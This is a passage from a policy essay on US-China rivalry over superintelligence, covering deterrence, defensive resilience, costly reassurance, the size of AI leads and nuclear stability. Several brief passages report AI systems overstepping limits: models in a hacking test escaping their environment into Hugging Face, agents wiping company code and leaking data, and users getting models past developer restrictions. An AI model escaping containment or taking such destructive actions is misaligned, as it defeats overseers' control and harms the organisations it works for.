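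Delaney has tried to quantify the prediction. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would set American development back by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one analyst's judgements, but they make a violent failure of MAIM about two-thirds as likely as its success, which should worry anyone who finds them plausible.

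Whether that gamble is worthwhile depends partly on how likely superintelligence is to escape control. Someone who thinks it almost certainly will without a long pause might accept a considerable risk of war to get one, but not someone who expects developers to solve the problem in time or who fears nuclear war above everything else. Delaney thinks research on alignment and verification is worth doing in either case.

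### Threats that support an agreement

Some of these problems would be smaller if states used the threat to enforce an agreement. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI proposed an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". An agreement would define the limit that states must not cross and could provide for inspectors, and an attack would punish a known breach. An attack would still risk war. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM would lead to such agreements, since wary states are unlikely to accept a halt unless they can detect and stop cheating.

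*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, would divide the power to enforce limits between an international body and individual states. The international body could cut off access to the chips and models under its control. States could halt dangerous work themselves, by means ranging from collective off-switches to unilateral intervention in extreme cases, partly to prevent the international body from becoming a tyranny itself.

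*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the nonprofit AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes how American and Chinese action could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course, which it calls Plan A. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, make laboratories more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes the aim as a verified slowdown in which no state could safely defect by turning a large computing cluster into a sudden superintelligence project.

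Deterring states from breaking the agreement could become harder over time. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that Plan A pauses software progress from about 2030 but lets computing power keep growing, about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. A state that broke the agreement in 2040 could therefore advance far faster than one that broke it in 2030, and its rivals would have much less time to notice and stop it.

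## The case for defensive preparation and reassurance

A state could also prepare to survive its rival's success instead of trying to control what the rival builds. It could then try to convince the rival that it has nothing to fear in return. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose the defensive part of this approach for the United States. In nuclear planning, a force that can ride out an attack can absorb a first strike and still retaliate, and the two RAND researchers drew on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

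They think an all-out race would endanger the United States, and that countries race because they expect whoever is first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder for a rival to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces as those forces change. It would not try to win the race or slow it down. A single strike could halt all the country's AI work if one data centre did it, but would remove only a tenth of the capacity if the work were spread across ten sites that could take over from each other. A rival would then have little to gain from starting a war with such a strike.

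Such defences are useful whoever is ahead and whatever the rival wants. They give an ambitious rival less to gain by attacking and a frightened government less reason to panic. They also make coming second less harmful, which in the RAND model of the race weakens the temptation to accelerate.

### Preparing to live with a rival's AI

Mazarr calls his version "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would gather better intelligence on the other's progress and on accidents and misuse, and each would invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Mazarr puts the most weight on resilience: he would conceal, disperse and harden AI sites, strengthen cybersecurity, train the public, and prepare essential services to keep working when damaged. He also wants the country to keep enough means of retaliation that no attacker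 could expect to strike without being punished.

Mazarr bases the proposal on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. He argues that even a brilliant AI would struggle with biology or strategy, because cause and effect are hard to separate in those fields, and that people would still have to test its discoveries and manufacture its designs. He therefore expects no single moment when one country could seize control of everything. He worries more about a growing series of separate incidents, such as a terrorist group designing a pathogen or a model causing harm on its own. He accepts that his reasoning would change if a single threshold appeared that threatened one side with strategic defeat.

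Resilience could also help a country recover after losing the race. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which are bound to happen in complex systems whose parts are tightly linked. AI agents have already wiped companies' code and leaked sensitive information. Jackson argues that the benefit of AI minus the harm from such accidents is what matters in the long run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country adopts advanced AI first, gains 100 a year from it and loses 50 a year to accidents. A second country starts two years later, gains the same 100 and loses only 30. The second country's total catches up seven years after the first country started, and is higher from then on. The example assumes that the first country doesn't use its two-year lead to stop the second from catching up, so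 it is of little use to anyone who expects the lead to bring a decisive strategic advantage.

Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen worry even less about the United States coming second. In *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in January 2026, they argue that a rival's lead matters only if it is large enough to endanger American security. They doubt it would be, because nuclear deterrence protects the United States. They would rely less on punitive trade measures, partly because China controls 98 per cent of the world's gallium supply. But they also want heavy investment in data centres and energy, and lighter regulation of technology companies. Mazarr wants continued investment too. This is a problem for the defensive position, because two countries that are each determined not to fall behind can race as hard as two that want to win.

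Contingency planning has fewer such side effects. In RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Matan Chorev and Joel Predd describe how events overturned the plans of three presidents. George W. Bush hoped to reduce American commitments abroad until the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab revolutions drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and the invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's attempt to build a predictable relationship with Russia. They argue that an AI crisis could force decisions on a president this decade, so officials need plans whether or not they expect much from AI. Participants in discussions summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) disagreed widely about when AGI would arrive, but several thought the case for early precautions had grown stronger as experts came to expect it sooner.

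The three precedents show that governments were unready, but not that a plan would have helped. Exercises can at least reveal what governments lack. In November 2026, Tobias Sytsma and colleagues at RAND reported on 26 games in the "Infinite Potential" series, which Predd and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. These games dealt with economic upheaval rather than war. Players listed the capabilities and procedures they thought a government would need to have ready before economic stability, public trust and technical control were all at risk at once.

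### Promises that cost something

Defences do not reassure a rival that expects to be crushed. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made it easy to do so. They are unsure whether AI could ever give a country such power, but a rival that believed it could might start a preventive war. Such a rival might not distinguish between AI built by private American companies and the government's own. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated this as a sign of American state power.

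Patell and Guest argue that the purpose of reassurance is to spare the United States a war that would do it great harm even if it won. This is their reply to Americans who would call reassurance an undeserved concession. They point out that at times during the Cold War, the United States shaped its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory.

A government gives up nothing by saying it is peaceful, so its statements are weak evidence of its intentions. Political scientists distinguish four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the government incurs a loss and whether its later conduct affects that loss.

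| Signal | When the government pays | Example | Does it reassure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break | Yes, if the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the promise |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI respect other countries' sovereignty | Hardly |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | A commitment to keep funding that research | Hardly |
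| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | A deposit with a neutral country | Yes, if the deposit exceeds the gain from breaking the promise |

Sunk and instalment costs fail to reassure China because a ruthless government has more to gain by appearing peaceful. Suppose a preventive war would leave the United States 20 units worse off. A peaceful government would bear up to 20 units of such costs to avoid it. A ruthless government that expected to gain a further 200 by dominating the world afterwards would bear up to 220. The ruthless government would therefore bear any cost that the peaceful one would, so China cannot use these costs to tell which of them it faces.

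In the basic version of Patell and Guest's model, tied hands and reducible costs don't reveal a government's character either, but they can make even a ruthless government behave if the penalty is large enough.

### When power and intentions change

A penalty large enough to make the United States keep a promise today may be far too small later. Suppose the United States would gain 10 by coercing China now, when China can still hit back, but would lose 30 in trade and alliances by breaking a public promise not to. Even a ruthless American government would keep the promise. Now suppose AI gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage and the gain rises to 200. The penalty is still at most 30, and probably less, because a country that dominates the world has less need of allies and trading partners, and they have fewer ways to punish it. A ruthless government would now break the promise.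 Chinese leaders can work this out in advance, so even if they rightly believe the promise today, it does not reassure them about when it would matter most. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

Intentions can also change, which they call the type shift problem. A new president may want different things, or the same president may become more ambitious once dominance is within reach. In their model, a rival compares the harm from war now with the risk of being crushed later. If war would do China 20 units of harm and being crushed would do 100, China does better to wait only if the chance of being crushed is below 20 per cent. Suppose China trusts the present American government completely but thinks each presidential election has a 10 per cent chance of producing one that would use its advantage. The risk is 19 per cent over two elections, which China can accept, but 27 per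 cent over three, which leads it to attack.

Patell and Guest reasonably reply that real governments are much less certain than this. Suppose China puts the chance that AI can give a decisive advantage at 50 per cent, the chance that the United States would get it first at 60 per cent, and the chance that the United States would then crush China at 40 per cent. The combined risk is 12 per cent, so China waits. The promise also may not have to last for ever, because China might catch up or find some other source of strength.

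The same numbers also show a weakness in the reply. If the technology worked and the United States were clearly about to get it, only the last figure would still apply, and 40 per cent is twice what China will tolerate. Reassurance is therefore needed least while the advantage is still in doubt and most just before the United States obtains it. This is a reason to start early, but also not to rely on reassurance alone in the final months.

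### Making promises harder to break

Patell and Guest suggest several steps that the United States could take soon. It could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force, give Congress more say over first strikes and covert action, and have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. A law giving Congress that say would need careful wording. A war powers bill introduced in 2014 covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-enabled first strike might meet neither condition. Each step is weak by itself, but several together might lower a rival's estimate of the danger enough to keep it from attacking.

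A stronger method would entirely remove the option of crushing a rival. American AI could lack the necessary abilities, such as designing radically new weapons, or could refuse to use them no matter who gave the order. Patell and Guest call these foreclosure guarantees and acknowledge several obstacles. Users can often get models to do what developers have tried to forbid. China would have to confirm that the known models were safe and that no secret ones existed. Ordinary research might produce a decisive weapon without anyone making a forbidden request. Each model would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the same limits. People may be unable to correct a rule that survives from one generation of AI to the next, so a guarantee meant to prevent war could make loss of control more likely.

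Three speculative measures would limit American weapons or put American property at risk. Under an escrow arrangement, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country that it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States couldn't simply withdraw the chips before attacking, as it could with a deposit, but it might take them back by force or consider their loss trivial beside the gains from dominance. "Active shields" are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, or that stop working inside a rival's borders. Under automatic degradation, an American first strike would shut down important American systems, such as the power supply to military data centres. The nuclear deal with Iran had a milder version, in which UN sanctions would return by default after a complaint of serious violations. But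 a rival might fake evidence of an American strike to disable American defences. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today, and they don't claim that it should.

### Whether the other side would feel safer

Even a purely defensive measure can alarm a rival if it also makes attacking safer. A system that finds a rival's mobile missiles before they launch threatens that rival's nuclear forces, while equipment that protects an airbase by jamming drones does not, though a government could describe both as ways to counter AI-enabled forces. How reassuring the Rideout strategy is therefore depends on which defences a government buys under that name. Active shields are one answer, because a weapon that only has to work out where it is would be easier to trust than one that has to judge whether a war has begun. But active shields would reassure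 China only if they made up much of the American arsenal and China could check that the United States was not building unrestricted replacements.

Hendrycks and Khoja warned that rivals might see very heavy fortification of the AI industry as an escalation, because it would leave them unable to stop a dangerous project. Mazarr has less reason to worry about this, since he thinks neither country could reliably destroy the other's AI without nuclear weapons. But his advice to conceal AI sites conflicts with his wish for transparency, and it would make foreclosure guarantees unworkable, because they require China to know that there are no secret data centres. Spreading the work across well-defended sites that both governments know about would give up some protection but keep the promises checkable.

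Both governments might welcome some security, because neither wants terrorists or smaller states to steal the best models. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage proposes a minimum level of protection for perhaps the world's five to ten most capable AI projects.

Announcing restraint can also backfire. If the Pentagon publicly tightened its rules for secret AI weapons, foreign governments might conclude that such weapons were close. Patell and Guest think the benefit probably outweighs this risk, because new rules would be only weak evidence that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage.

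Reassurance also does not address China's fear that the United States could lose control of its AI. Delaney considers that outcome no better for China than American domination, and even a sincere promise not to crush China would not prevent it. Frelinger and Mueller do not try to slow development, so their strategy does not remove this reason for a preventive attack. Mazarr's idea of resilience includes work on alignment and control, which helps only if China can see that the work is succeeding.

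### Whether resilience can keep up

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that defence will require entirely new protections, repairs to existing ones, and faster responses than anyone is prepared for. If a power company takes two years to replace its control software, and AI time horizons keep doubling roughly every four months, as they have recently, the new software will face models with horizons 64 times as long as when the work began. Longer horizons don't translate directly into more dangerous attacks, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. But they still have to install the repairs, often in equipment they cannot switch off, while an attacker needs to find only one remaining flaw. Utilities could therefore fall behind even if AI progresses as gradually as Mazarr expects.

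*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, applies the objection to nuclear weapons. Its author argues that a nuclear arsenal only gives a state time to build more resilient forces, and that a state without comparable AI could not build them fast enough. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon replies that a state without AGI would have many ways to keep some cities at risk, including smuggled bombs. If the essay is right, resilience protects only countries that stay close to the AI frontier, and Mazarr's insistence on continued investment becomes the central part of his strategy.

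Brundage suggests using shared standards for AI models to gain time for civilian defences. For a while, for example, only the most capable models will be much help to someone planning a biological attack. Standards for testing those models, and for deciding which ones developers may release for anyone to download, could prolong that period while hospitals and other services prepare. The standards would restrict access to some AI but not necessarily slow its development, so a government could adopt them alongside the Rideout strategy.

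## Whether the first state to build advanced AI would gain a lasting advantage

The defensive strategies of Mazarr and of Frelinger and Mueller make sense only if a country can tolerate coming second. It can if the winner's lead fades within a year, or makes the winner rich without giving it much power over others. In that case, racing brings little benefit to weigh against the risk of losing control of AI, and a rival has no good reason to start a war to stop a country that is racing. If the lead lasts and lets the winner dominate everyone else, both racing and attacking can look like self-defence.

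To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the leading state would have to complete three steps. First, its AI would have to speed up AI research so much that rivals could not keep up. Second, it would have to turn its better AI into weapons, cyberattacks or industrial output. Third, it would have to prevent retaliation by its main rivals, which have nuclear weapons. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, one of the *Situational Awareness* essays, Aschenbrenner expects all of this within about a decade, with superhuman hacking that cripples a rival's forces, robots that raise economic growth to tens of per cent a year, and impenetrable missile defences. If each step had an even chance of succeeding once the previous one had, the leader would have a one-in-eight chance of completing all three, which is still enough to alarm a government that expects to be on the losing side.

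### How far ahead the leader is

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

The newest measurement, from the British government's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in October with one that Anthropic released in June. The two did about equally well on three simulated networks, and neither completed the hardest one. In July the institute had estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed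 models at such tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It thinks the gap has stayed about the same since July.

Estimates of the gap between AI models differ partly because they rely on different tests. *How far behind are open models?* pools 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are eight to ten months behind on tests with private data but only four to six months behind on tests with public data, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of an American model within 93 days on one index, but on another it was still 11 to 12 points below the best closed models. Percentages can make the gap look even smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a difference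 of 2.7 per cent from Stanford University's AI Index, but a few points near the top of a test can represent months of progress.

Four to eight months is a reasonable summary of the gap between released models. Nobody outside the companies can measure their unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

The same lag also matters more when AI improves faster. If time horizons double every four months, a model that is six months behind can handle tasks about a third as long as the leader's. If they doubled every two months, it could handle tasks only an eighth as long.

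Theft can shorten the lag. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to follow closely behind, letting the Americans reach AGI first, then obtaining the results by espionage and trying to put them to better use. But a stolen model still needs chips to run on. If China copied the best American model on the day it was finished but had only a fifth as many suitable chips, it could run only a fifth as many copies, whether for research or for defending its networks. Chip controls can therefore preserve part of a lead even when the model is stolen. The United States has not applied them consistently. Rendall and colleagues point to its decision to allow exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

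### Whether a lead grows or fades

The leads that countries gained from most earlier technologies shrank as other countries copied the technologies. AI could be an exception if better AI makes further improvements easier. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), simulates both possibilities. It gives one of two economies a head start of three to 24 months and tracks the gap between them for 20 years.

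The result depends mostly on whether a technological lead shrinks or grows on its own. Suppose the leader's AI is 65 per cent better than the follower's when the head start ends. At Sytsma's decay rate for a world where AI progress stalls, the lead would fall to 15 per cent after five years. At the growth rate for an intelligence explosion, it would rise to 128 per cent, without counting any gains from using its AI more widely or buying more hardware.

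The two economies converged in about a fifth of the simulations. In 39 to 62 per cent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, with the share depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment could respond. Self-reinforcing AI progress was present in 96 per cent of these cases.

These percentages depend on the assumptions Sytsma fed into the model, so they are not forecasts. He drew the rate at which the technology gap grows or shrinks evenly from a range between −0.30 and 0.50, which means about five in eight simulations assumed that AI progress feeds on itself. Roughly 78 per cent of those ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the rest. The model therefore shows how much the outcome depends on self-reinforcing progress, but not how likely such progress is. METR's finding that AI already accelerates research at Anthropic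 makes it more plausible, although the lead over China would grow only if Chinese developers did not get a similar boost from their own models.

Even with self-reinforcing progress, the hundredfold gap took about ten years to appear on average. That is much slower than the sudden victory many advocates of racing fear, but waiting still puts the follower at a disadvantage. Sytsma tested cases in which the follower began a package of strong measures to slow the leader's research and hardware growth once the leader was five times richer. The measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 12 per cent of cases with it. A government that expects an intelligence explosion therefore has a reason to act early, while the evidence for one is still weak.

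Sytsma does not claim that a country far ahead could force others to obey it. The model assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely and never escapes control.

### From AGI to power

CNAS identifies five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects. None of these is automatic. A state gains power from AGI only if it finds valuable tasks that AGI can do more cheaply than the alternatives.

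Growth and military strength both depend on people and factories. James Fearon, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, imagines that AGI produces a brilliant design for a swarm of drones. People would still have to build the factories, make thousands of small production decisions, and teach the armed forces to use the drones. Many of these decisions set one part of an organisation against another, and greater intelligence does not remove the conflict. Fearon therefore suspects that the country that best reorganises its defence industry will make the biggest military gains, and that may not be the country that builds AGI first.

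The delay could be shorter than Fearon expects. Aschenbrenner thinks robots will take over physical work too, so fewer people would have to cooperate to turn a design into a weapon. Cyberattacks don't need factories. Fearon accepts that a state could gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least for a while, if it could disable its rival's military communications and remove every intruder from its own. AI that improved targeting could likewise help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Such an advantage could decide the war the two countries are most likely to fight, though it would fall far short of world domination.

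Fearon doubts that AGI would let a government persuade foreign publics of whatever it liked. He expects propaganda from many sources to make people more divided and less willing to trust anyone. This would weaken the leading country too if its own politics were open to such campaigns.

Loss of control and political upheaval could leave the first country to build AGI worse off. A state whose AI escapes control has lost the power it was racing for. Even AI that works as intended could disrupt society enough to weaken the government.

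### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Even a much richer country with better weapons could not safely invade a nuclear power. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons protect it well against invasion. Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict since then to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome.

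A state could use AI to dominate other nuclear powers only if AI undermined nuclear deterrence. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, wrote about this possibility in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and discussed it with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They said that if AI does undermine deterrence, it could make one state unrivalled in its ability to threaten and coerce others. Rodriguez thinks the question of whether AI will undermine deterrence may be the most important in geopolitics.

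Fearon expects deterrence to survive, and he takes the possible threats one by one.

| What AI might make possible | Fearon's countermeasures |
|---|---|
| Breaking into the systems that control nuclear weapons | Cut them off from outside networks, and protect radio messages with printed tables of random codes |
| Finding and destroying submarines, mobile missiles and bombers | Use decoys, keep bombers in the air, and hide weapons in lakes, on the seabed or in space |
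| Shooting down every missile | Use missiles that change course unpredictably, undersea drones, or small bombs smuggled into the rival's country |
| Controlling the minds of leaders or officers | None that he can think of, though he considers the threat fanciful |

A disarming strike would have to work almost perfectly the first time, because nobody can rehearse it and a single surviving weapon is enough to destroy a city. Suppose an attacker has to destroy 100 weapons and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, it will destroy them all only 37 per cent of the time. Even at 99.9 per cent for each weapon, at least one will survive about one time in ten.

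The weapons' chances of surviving would not be independent, because a way to see through the oceans could expose every submarine at once, however many there were. Fearon's argument therefore relies less on the number of weapons than on having several kinds that would not all fail for the same reason.

The argument also relies on countermeasures being ready in time. One of its examples is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia appears to have developed partly because of American missile defences. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting such defences, and Russia unveiled the torpedo in 2018. Russia did not have to hurry, since those defences could not have stopped a large attack. A state whose rival made a century of military progress in ten years would have to respond much faster.

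*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Govind Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large enough lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible. Such a strike could begin and end a great-power war within hours. The lead would not have to last, because a state that used it to destroy its rival's arsenal would make its advantage permanent. Fearon thinks leaders would rarely see enough to gain from such a gamble. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

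Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence, because people cannot yet conceive of it, so he asks instead what it would be unable to do. Rendall and his co-authors object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. Humans who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

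This is a good reason not to treat Fearon's list as complete, but it doesn't show how likely an unknown weapon is. It also doesn't help the case for racing. Fearon points out that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, no safeguards would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with it. The case for making sure that nobody builds superintelligence therefore gets stronger the more powerful it is expected to be.

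Fearon is most convincing about weapons that someone has to build and deploy, because rivals would have some chance to notice and respond. But the world could become more dangerous even if deterrence survived. A country that hid bombs in its rival's cities, or launched missiles that it could not contact afterwards, would keep its ability to retaliate but raise the risk of accidental war.

### The advantage that governments believe in

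Leaders act on what they think AI can do. Mueller argues that their beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than when it arrives or what it can actually do. If two governments each expect the winner to dominate, that is enough to start a race, even if both are wrong.

Beliefs about who is ahead can change overnight. Until July 2026, American officials took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one set of tests of front-end coding, the work of building what users see on a website. Axios ran the story under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government testers, then found Kimi K3 well below the latest frontier models at hacking, which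 matters far more to a military planner than web design. A president who had read only the headline might have concluded that the United States no longer had a lead that would let it slow down for safety.

False beliefs are particularly dangerous where nuclear weapons are concerned. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that technological progress and beliefs about it both affect the risks countries will take in bringing AI into their nuclear forces. A government that overrates its rival's AI might, for example, automate its own warning systems before they are reliable. Rendall and his co-authors add that fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis even if the fear were unjustified.

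Independent testing can correct mistakes about the size of a lead, but not about how much the lead would help in a nuclear war. Because nobody can test a disarming strike, neither the attacker nor the defender can be sure whether it would work. A nervous defender will probably add warheads and hiding places until it feels safe, which worsens the security dilemma.

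## Whether China and Russia are racing, and how each side reacts to the other

American officials tend to assume that China is racing them to superintelligence. An American sprint could provoke China to start racing if it isn't already, while restraint could let China take the lead if it is. Which risk is greater depends partly on what counts as racing, but more on what China's leaders want and how they react to the United States.

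### The dispute over the name

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, denied that there was an AI arms race. He used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which comparable rivals are in an arms race only if competition between them makes their military spending grow abnormally fast. Military budgets normally grow by 4 or 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 per cent, and sometimes by 20 to 25. American military research on AI cost about $5 billion in 2020, only 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre also argued that AI is not a weapon but a technology like electricity, and noted that most of the money for it comes from companies that are not building arms.

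He still held this view in October 2025, when he told Rodriguez that AI accounted for roughly 1 per cent of the American defence budget. He called the rivalry an "adoption competition", in which finding the best uses for a technology matters more than having it first. He sees a contest in speed as the nearest thing to an arms race. If one army lets machines make faster decisions, even bad ones, its rival may feel forced to do the same.

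Military spending is a poor test for software, though. Suppose AI takes 0.7 per cent of a military budget and spending on it grows by 20 per cent a year, while the whole budget grows by 4 per cent. After ten years AI would still take less than 3 per cent. Most AI development is also funded outside military budgets. One per cent of a trillion-dollar defence budget would be $10 billion, whereas Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced for this year at $650 billion. Some of what companies build has military uses from the start. In *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026), the Chinese commentator Zhou Li reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities. Intelligence agencies can use GLM-5.3 too,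 because anyone can download it.

Kot replies to Scharre that states can race without abnormal military spending. The United States and China are competing to develop AI and spread it through their economies because each fears falling behind, and Kot considers "arms race" an imperfect but useful metaphor for this competition. Other critics object that an international community of researchers develops AI, rather than nations. Kot answers that governments decide how open that community can be and have been reasserting control over trade and technology.

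Scharre would accept much of this. He wrote in 2021 that nations might well be in a technology race, and that "security dilemma" described their military rivalry better than "arms race". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disagrees more deeply with the race story. He calls it a dangerous fiction because the evidence does not establish that China has a drive for superintelligence, and because Americans who act on the story could create that drive. Budget figures can't settle his objection, because it is about China's aims.

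### What China is aiming at

China's official plans are mostly about putting AI to use. China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, according to Lu Chuanying of Tongji University in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the Tsinghua University collection that also contains Qi's essay. Since its national AI plan of 2017, the government has concentrated on computing networks, data and applications, and in January 2026 it issued measures to bring AI into manufacturing. Lu contrasts this with an American strategy of concentrating resources on ever more capable models.

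American analysts also describe Chinese policy as moderate, though they lack the reasons a scholar in China has to do so. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want a powerful general-purpose technology rather than AGI. The American Enterprise Institute's *China’s AI Strategy* points to a Politburo study session in April 2025 whose main message was self-reliance and an "application-oriented approach". According to the journal American Affairs, the most influential view in China is that AI is something like electricity, a comparison Scharre also makes.

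Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) read some of the same policies differently in *China's Embodied AI*. They find that China supports embodied AI, meaning AI in robots, drones and other machines that act in the physical world, both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI. Its Chinese advocates tend to doubt that larger language models will ever reach AGI, and think that machines have to learn from the physical world. China's current five-year plan mentions embodied AI. An American analyst therefore could not tell from a subsidy for factory robots alone whether it was ordinary industrial policy or a different route to AGI.

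Some Chinese companies are more openly ambitious than their government. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist regards AI that improves itself as "a very plain idea". Chinese companies seem to jacquesthibs to take AGI seriously now, but not yet superintelligence.

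In the August 2026 CNAS report, Jacob Stokes considers four interpretations of whether and how far China is pursuing AGI, and finds that its approach is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but it does not guide Chinese AI development as it guides Silicon Valley's, and it may never do so. This is probably the fairest reading of the evidence. It gives Washington limited comfort, because if Beijing changed its mind, it could turn to Chinese companies that are already building frontier models.

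The evidence of competition is much stronger for military adoption. Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization" of China's armed forces, which he wants to be world-class by the middle of the century. Qi, writing in the Tsinghua collection, notes that China says it does not seek an AI arms race and that senior American officers have also tried to signal restraint, but he doubts that either country would accept looking weak when the other deploys something new.

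### A warning in the Party's journal

China's leaders might also hold back because they fear losing control of AI. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, in which Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan also warns that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. The LessWrong post quotes Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, as calling this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

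The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Qing Yuan gives more space to inequality between countries, citing World Bank figures that a few rich countries have 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital. Qing Yuan does not call for a slowdown, and the essay's proposals for cooperation begin with uncontroversial subjects such as public health and disaster relief. Some Chinese readers also take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean a burst of progress. Even so, the journal's editors repeated the sentence on 27 November in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), a shorter article on *Qiushi*'s website.

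In July, OpenAI disclosed that models in a hacking test had broken out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within days, *Who Takes the Blame if AI Escapes Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026), an earlier commentary on the same website, presented the incident as proof of what happens when a country leaves AI to the market and gives safety too little attention. A government that reasons this way could conclude that it should build advanced AI first because it would be more careful than the Americans. This is Tan's "saviour premium", and Aschenbrenner makes the same argument with the countries reversed. By November, though, Qing Yuan was describing loss of control as a danger that no country could handle alone.

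In the formal models, American alarm about AI changes little unless China shares it. The *Qiushi* essay is some evidence that fear of losing control of AI is becoming respectable in the Party. But the essay may reflect only the journal's view, not a change of policy, and Chinese companies are still pursuing self-improving AI. China's chip purchases, its training runs, and any rules that delayed a Chinese model would be better evidence of what the government is prepared to give up.

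### Who responds to whom

People often pair an American event with a later Chinese one, or the reverse, as evidence that the two countries are reacting to each other. Some of these pairs support that claim much better than others.

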